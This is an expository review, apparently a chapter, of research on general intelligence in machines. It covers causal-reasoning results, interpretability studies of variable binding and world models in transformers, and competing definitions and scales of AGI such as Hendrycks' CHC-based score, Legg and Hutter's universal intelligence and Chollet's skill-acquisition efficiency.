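The evidence is strongest for the middle level, doing. GPT-6 Astra can discover the effects of interventions in unfamiliar systems and act on them, although it repaired only about half of the systems and did badly when a system had two independent causes. Most other models were much less reliable. At the level of seeing, models draw the right diagram from a description and analyse data competently, but they often fail to notice when the data can't support a causal conclusion.

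The evidence is least clear on whether AI systems can imagine what would have happened otherwise. GPT-5.5 scored 94 per cent on CLadder's deterministic counterfactual questions but 50 per cent on CounterBench's, and it often made mistakes with simulators even though it had all the rules. These results may be out of date, because Clarke and colleagues did not test any GPT-6 model. Running GPT-6 Astra on CounterBench and checking its reasoning would show whether the low scores come from a lasting weakness, an older model or badly posed questions.

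## Studies of the inner workings of neural networks

Jensen's remark that a process could be discovered by observing one person also applies to machines. If general intelligence consists in manipulating variables or modelling causes, any system that has it must contain a mechanism for doing so. Factor analysis and test scores cannot identify that mechanism, but researchers can look for it in an artificial network by recording every number inside the network and changing any of them, which is impossible with a living brain.

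### Changing a network's internal activity

Most of these studies use transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and represents each one as a long list of numbers, or *vector*. It updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's vector to predict the next token.

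Researchers can study the vectors by training a simple program, called a *probe*, to read some fact from them. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers have to intervene in the network's activity to find out what it does use. In one method, called *patching*, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as expected.

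### A network that learned to follow variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 450,000 short computer programs. Each program had 16 lines that gave values to variables, followed by a question about the value of one variable. In a shortened example, the lines might be a = 5, d = 2, b = a, e = d, c = b, and the question might be the value of c. The network has to go from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 5, while ignoring d and e. The chains had up to four steps, and some distracting chains branched off the correct one.

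The network learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | With a digit, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often with the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | By following the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase worked because long chains tend to start near the top and line 1, which has no earlier variable to refer to, always contains a number. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

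To see how the trained network followed a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activity into the original run, one place at a time. In a program with the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value moved from the 8 to the b on the next line of the chain, and then to the q on the line after that, in layers 6 to 9 of the network's 12. Heads in layer 11 then copied the value to the end of the question. One head in layer 8 helped with both the second and the third step. For four-step chains, however, the researchers could not trace the value past the second line.

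The network also stored names and numbers in different parts of its vectors. Swapping only the number part had the expected effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name part had it 87 per cent of the time. This is close to what the variable account requires, since a placeholder has to stay distinct from its value.

No single vector held a complete table of the variables, and a probe could recover only 31 per cent of their values from any one place. Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only the variables it needs. The table is more likely to be spread across the lines of the program, because the question comes last and a transformer of this kind can't use later text when processing earlier text. It therefore has to process the chains before anything indicates which one matters.

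When the answer was on line 1, the trained network still used the old shortcut of copying it almost directly to the end. It used the slower mechanism only when the shortcut would have failed. This didn't affect accuracy on programs of the usual length. On programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1 but stayed high if it was further down.

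The network could also handle chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines, which is impressive because it was trained on at most four. This doesn't show that it repeated one operation 13 times. It had only 12 layers, so it must have covered several steps at once or found the answer in some other way. If the programs had their usual length, such a long chain would also leave few other numbers that the network could mistake for the answer.

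### Tags that link names to facts

Large language models face a similar problem with ordinary sentences. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to link Bob to Thailand, and its training can't have supplied that link. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add the same tag, which they call a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair:

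Alice + tag 1, France + tag 1, Bob + tag 2, Thailand + tag 2

The tags are vectors, so researchers can add and subtract them. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect.

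Feng and Steinhardt also transplanted tags between tasks. In a version with three people, accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, and 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47 per cent. The models used a different method altogether for one question-answering task.

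With longer lists, models combine several methods of recalling which items go together. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models a list of people and what they love, then asked questions such as who loves pie. The models relied partly on each pair's position in the list. In one small model, given a list of 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer for the first and last groups but only about 20 per cent of answers for those in the middle. For the middle groups, the models relied more on a direct link from one item to the other, or on a pointer to the answer itself. A simulation that combined all three methods reproduced the models' predictions with 95 per cent agreement.

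Models also have to update their bindings when the facts change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how language models do this after a swap between boxes, but it covers only a single swap, not a story in which objects keep moving.

### Rules that apply to any word

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the model Llama3-70B could work out a rule, which is harder than following a stated link. They gave it a written version of the patterns that Marcus had played to infants. For example, after "cat blue cat" and "tree seven tree", the model should complete "lamp ice" with "lamp". It was correct 95 per cent of the time with randomly chosen words.

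Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that together produce the answer. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as a repeat of the first (A) or the second (B). Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict that an A comes next, whichever word that is. Heads in later layers look up the word that currently fills the role of A, "lamp".

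To check that the early heads represent the role and not just the word, the researchers copied activity between examples like "cat blue cat" and "blue cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word has a different role in each. This pushed the model towards the answer that fits the other example's rule. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were disabled.

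The marks kept some traces of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, as people also do. Their experiment covered only two very simple rules, so it can't show that the model solves harder problems in the same way.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of tasks. They start from the fact that adding up the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" gives the same total whichever animal chases the other. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every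 number in its role's vector, and then adding the results, gives:

cats chase dogs: (2, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3)

dogs chase cats: (1, 0, 3, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 3, 1)

The totals now differ, even though both sentences use the same four vectors.

McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to GPT-OSS, a downloadable model from OpenAI, and replaced the model's vectors for the input with the formula's. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. They also used the formula to edit the model's vectors. When they edited the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that "polite" applied to the economists instead, the model usually responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90 per cent of the time on average.

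These results are good evidence that a fairly large model represents roles separately from what fills them. But the researchers had to supply a list of possible roles for each task, and the formula describes the vectors without explaining how the model produces them. Studies like this also require access to a model's internal activity, so their findings may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

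### Collections of shortcuts

Other studies have found less orderly mechanisms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", and classifies individual units by the numerical patterns they respond to. For example, one unit might make answers between 80 and 90 more likely, while another does the same for answers that end in 5. Together they would pick out 85 as the answer to 47 + 38, although neither unit computes the sum.

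Arithmetic was also the only one of the six tasks in McCoy and colleagues' study for which their formula did not work well on combinations of words and roles that they had left out when fitting it. This could be because the network does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, which need not treat a number the same way in every position.

Heuristics can also involve variables, however. For example, the rule "if the last digits add up to 15, the answer ends in 5" holds for any two numbers. But a bag of heuristics lacks a single procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, that works for numbers of any length.

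In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) show that the variety of the training data can determine which kind of solution a network learns. They trained small networks on the two patterns from the Llama experiment, then changed a network's internal mark from A to B or the reverse. If the network's answer switched to fit the other rule, the network was using the mark. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000.

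In another experiment, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B throughout training. The networks still answered nearly all questions of the same kind correctly, but changing the mark had almost no effect because they had learned which role each word takes. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with 10,000 words still succeeded. Networks can therefore score highly on familiar questions using either method.

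Even a simple network without attention learned to use abstract marks when its data was varied enough. This counts against the view that networks need built-in parts for handling variables. But it does not weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about guarantees, because the same kind of network learned a shortcut when its data was less varied.

### Planets and board games

Networks might also learn a model of the world that produced their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions.

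Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

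The network did not need the law of gravitation to predict orbits, since Kepler predicted them accurately from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained them. Richens and colleagues' theorem also allows a system with one narrow goal to lack a full model of its environment. The experiment shows that excellent predictions are weak evidence that a system has a model useful for other questions.

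Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

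When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The reason is that, over a short interval,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × interval²

To predict the orbit, the network still needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve without working out the acceleration. Transformers can learn something like Newton's model, but here they needed a hint from people who knew that the recent past was enough.

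A network trained on the board game Othello provides better evidence of a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A probe could still read from its vectors whether each square was empty or held a black or white piece. When the researchers changed the vectors to represent a different board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

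Vafa and colleagues asked whether networks like this would also use the board to learn something new. They gave every possible board a random label, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen a game scored 0.71. Learning Othello did improve the scores of four other types of network. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced one with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves.

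These findings are compatible, because a network can use a representation for one purpose without being able to use it for another. This matters for generality, because a model that only helps predict legal moves would be useless for finding a plan like the telephone call in the Go example.

### Mechanisms with a limited range

A mechanism can manipulate variables even if it works only up to a certain size. An eight-digit calculator still adds, and people manipulate variables even though they can relate only about four at once. The cause of a system's errors is more informative than the existence of a limit. If the system fails on longer lists whichever names they contain, it probably has a general mechanism with limited capacity. If it fails on particular words or combinations missing from its training, it has probably learned the cases it handles one by one.

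By this standard, the network that followed chains of variables did well. It learned just as successfully when Wu and colleagues left out a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers. But its shortcut failed when only the length of the program changed, and its variables could take just ten values. Llama's mechanism handles a much wider range, including arbitrary words, though it does not treat them all exactly alike.

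McCoy and colleagues argue that networks are nearly, but not fully, symbolic systems. Part of their evidence comes from a program they trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors. It reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from the real vectors, but 96 per cent from the cleaner versions produced by the formula, which it had never seen in training. The program had evidently learned to rely on a symbolic pattern that the real vectors contain only imperfectly. Their view fits the experiments better than the claim that networks either have variables or lack them.

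### Whether one mechanism serves many domains

A mechanism for variables would explain generality only if a system used it for many kinds of problem. Feng and Steinhardt's transplants are the most direct evidence of such reuse, because tags from a task about fruit worked in one about capital cities. GPT-OSS's use of roles in logic, programming and grammar is weaker evidence, since the best formulas needed different roles for each task. Tasks could also share a format for storing variables without sharing any other computation.

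Researchers could test this idea by disabling the attention heads that Llama uses for abstract patterns and then giving it problems in logic, programming and causal reasoning. If it became worse at all of these but could still recall facts and write fluent sentences, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism for reasoning. They would need to test the other abilities too because some parts of a network may be necessary for everything it does, like the battery that runs Jensen's two motors.

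*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related experiment on multilingual models. Disabling units active in more than one language did disproportionately more harm than disabling units specific to a single language. This suggests the languages share some machinery, but a model could still use different machinery for geometry and for law.

Studies of this kind could also connect the two meanings of general intelligence. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding tags work more reliably in larger models, which also tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. Researchers could test whether better binding contributes to those scores by strengthening it in copies of one model and seeing which scores rise. If scores rose on many unrelated benchmarks, differences in binding could explain part of the general factor across models.

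## Proposed definitions and scales of general intelligence in machines

To judge whether a machine has general intelligence, or how much, researchers need a definition they can apply to a single system. Some have scored machines on each of the human abilities that psychometricians list. Others define general intelligence by how well a system does in many environments, how efficiently it learns, or whether it can reach goals that are new to it.

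### A scale built from human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities derived from the CHC model, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The test leaves out touch and movement because it is meant to measure only mental abilities.

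| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
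| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the scale's tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Many of the tasks come from tests that psychologists give to people, and graders can use whichever tests are best at the time. To see whether a model invents facts, for example, a grader might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. Graders should also rephrase questions in case the developer trained the model on them. This keeps the scale useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark, but two graders may give the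 same model different scores.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes most of GPT-5's gains to improvements in images, sound and mathematics, and to its ability to take in much longer texts. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still used the published scores. The 57 points therefore describe a model from 2025. GPT-5's reasoning score of 7 is probably too low for today's best systems, which do at least as well as typical people on the ARC-AGI puzzles, one of the challenges Hendrycks and colleagues place under reasoning.

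The weights within the ten abilities are harder to defend than the equal weighting across them, which may sound neutral. Recognising speech is worth 4 points and deduction 2. Planning is worth 1, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks for language, reasoning, vision and mathematics but none for sensory and motor ability would score 50 per cent on it.

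Hendrycks and colleagues' scale uses the CHC list of abilities but not the correlations behind it. An AI system's score is the sum of its own results, whereas computing g requires results from many systems. Psychologists also grouped the CHC abilities by how people's scores cluster, and when Ilić and Gignac sorted language models' tests in a similar way, the tests did not fall into the same groups.

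Correlations between abilities affect how informative even a simple average is. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports correlations of about 0.60 to 0.65 between people's broad abilities, so a person's average is a reasonable guide to each ability. GPT-5's average of 5.7 out of 10 is a poor guide to its abilities, because it scores 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories.

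*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, notes that using an existing list prevents a developer from passing by choosing the domains in which its system excels. But it also notes that breadth here means covering many domains, and does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

### Combining uneven scores

If a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0.

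Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits the geometric mean better than the sum they use. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system can gain 9 points for speed even if it cannot retain anything between sessions.

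Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers both kinds of mean:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, when p is −1. For nine scores of 100 and one of 10, the three means are 91, 79 and 53. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent instead of 27, and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent instead of 58 (Fourati's figure; the table gives 57).

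These numbers depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with what is in effect a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16 per cent. If the replacement were a hundredth of full marks, the mean would be about 39 per cent, although GPT-5 would be no better at anything. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, but this is little reason to prefer the measure, because the two scores would not have been close if the puzzles had been easier.

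The best mean for combining the scores depends on what the system has to do. A translator can manage without calculus, so strength in languages makes up for weakness in mathematics. A system that forgets everything overnight can't run a project that lasts for weeks, however good its mathematics is. No single formula can be right for both jobs, which is a good reason to publish the separate scores.

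### Profiles instead of a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present a framework for Google DeepMind that names ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They propose giving the same unpublished tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining these results into a total.

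They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, it would be one in 11. Being above the median on every faculty is therefore a much higher standard than being an average person, and how much higher depends on the correlations that g summarises.

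An earlier DeepMind scale, Levels of AGI, compares systems with skilled people rather than all adults. Most adults can't draft a contract, so a model could easily outperform the median adult at law and still be worse than the median lawyer. The scale calls a system "competent AGI" if it outperforms half of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that even the 2025 update placed AI one level lower, at "emerging AGI".

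Researchers also disagree about whether a system's tools should count toward its intelligence. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, although they admit this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some tools as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Suppose a model writes notes to a file and reads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues could count this as memory if the file is part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would more likely say the model still can't store memories.

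Existing tests don't yet cover the whole profile. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to help build the missing tests.

### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind framework, had proposed a definition that made no reference to human abilities nearly two decades earlier. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as

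Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has about one in a million. The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

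Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general procedure can find K. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may still be running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, so that a tester could give up on slow programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula can also define intelligence over a smaller set of environments.

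K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. Although the definition avoids favouring the tasks that humans are good at, the choice of language still affects which environments matter most, and could therefore change the ranking of two real agents.

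### Efficiency in learning new skills

An agent's universal intelligence depends on how well it performs, not on how it learned to perform that well. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can produce it for almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Roughly, for each task,

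efficiency = skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the test situations are less like those the system practised on. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at the same game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although they would score the same on a test of final skill.

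Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by program length, so it can't be computed exactly either. It is also hard to apply to language models. Their training text could count as experience or, once training is over, as prior knowledge. Either way, there is so much of it that they would seem very inefficient compared with a child. A fair comparison would have to include what evolution contributed to the child's brain, and nobody knows how to measure that in the same units.

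Chollet proposes comparing systems with humans on tasks that require only the kind of knowledge humans start with. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to do this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the ARC-AGI-3 games leave out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. But a good score doesn't show how much a model was trained on similar puzzles beforehand.

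*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the only thing people ordinarily mean by the word. A doctor who works out the cause of a baffling illness seems intelligent, even if the doctor took decades to acquire the necessary knowledge.

### Novel goals and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai also think learning is too narrow a basis for a definition, because learning efficiency is only one of the 17 broad abilities in a recent version of the CHC model. They define a system's intelligence as its maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computation. To measure it, researchers would need standardised tasks that are new to the system and have answers experts agree on.

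Novelty separates intelligence from *achievement*, which comes from instruction or practice in a particular subject. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating lists of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven digits, but after roughly 250 hours of practice the students could repeat 68 and 82. This kind of training rarely helps with anything else, and another study found that practice with digits did not even improve memory for letters. The two students' digit spans after this practice were therefore a poor measure of their intelligence.

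In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than intelligence, because developers often trained them on the kind of material in the tests. That conclusion is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has repaired simulated systems in which researchers had assigned the causes at random, so that no training text could have contained the answers. For most tasks, though, outsiders can't check what a model was trained on. A task can also be only partly new, as when a puzzle has new shapes but a familiar rule.

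Gignac and Szodorai define *artificial general intelligence* separately, as whatever AI systems' scores on varied tests have in common. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they keep the correlations between test scores that define g. Under this definition, no single system can be an AGI, and a group of weak systems could show AGI as clearly as a group of strong ones. The definition is consistent with psychology, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular machine can do what people can.

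### One system under three definitions

Suppose a language model matches a well-educated adult in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but remembers nothing from earlier conversations. It also learns unfamiliar games slowly, needing 1,000 rounds of one new card game to play as well as an adult does after 20.

On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the model scores 90 points and falls short of AGI only because of its memory. Its slowness in learning the card game doesn't lower its score as long as it passes the reasoning tests. Under Chollet's definition, that slowness is the main problem, because the model needed 50 times as much practice as the adult and far more training beforehand. Adding a long-term memory could raise its score on the first scale to 100 without helping it learn a new game any faster.

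Under Legg and Hutter's definition, how the model compares with the adult depends on the environment. Suppose an environment consists of 100,000 equally valuable rounds of the card game, played in one conversation. Even if the model won nothing in the first 1,000 rounds, it would lose only 1 per cent of the total value, so it would do nearly as well as the adult. If each conversation ended after 1,000 rounds, the model would have to start learning again every time, and the adult would do far better.

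### Doubts about a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of general intelligence could be the correct one. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but see no principled way to list all possible goals and environments and weight them. Someone else could always choose different but equally reasonable weights and get a very different ranking.

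They call thinking that resembles ours *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image-recognition system might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They consider this weak evidence against the system's general intelligence, since optical illusions fool people too. A high score on an IQ test would be equally weak evidence in its favour.

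Some comparisons are possible even with arbitrary weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so it has the higher total with any positive weights. The weights affect which total is higher only when each system is better at something, as when we compare GPT-5 with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, which the positive manifold contradicts. Their argument is more convincing for comparisons between very different kinds of mind.

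In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring *generality* instead of intelligence. Generality is a model's average performance over the tasks it might be given. They reject the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent all others and that success comes from an inner property called intelligence. As evidence, they note that the models that do best on ARC-AGI are not always the ones people prefer to use.

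Their approach suits a company that knows what it wants a model to do. But measuring generality across all tasks requires deciding how likely each task is, which raises the problem of weights again. One solution is Legg and Hutter's formula, which treats simpler environments as more likely.

Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences, because one model may fail at easy tasks and another only at hard ones. They therefore measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by this spread. This measure makes sense only for comparing models with the same overall ability. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, the second has eight times the spread by their formula, and so an eighth of the generality, even though it can do everything the first can.

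Krakauer suggests speaking of the "Dimension of Intelligence", which allows for people, animals and machines being competent in different parts of a space of abilities. One can estimate the number of dimensions in a set of scores by dividing 1 by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. Five equal components give 5, and one component that explains all the variance gives 1. The first component's share was 90 per cent for the models and benchmarks in Krakauer's main data set, which gives about 1.2, so a single scale loses little information about those scores. But like g, this number describes a group of systems and a set of tests, and it could be close to 1 even if none of the systems could do anything the tests left out.
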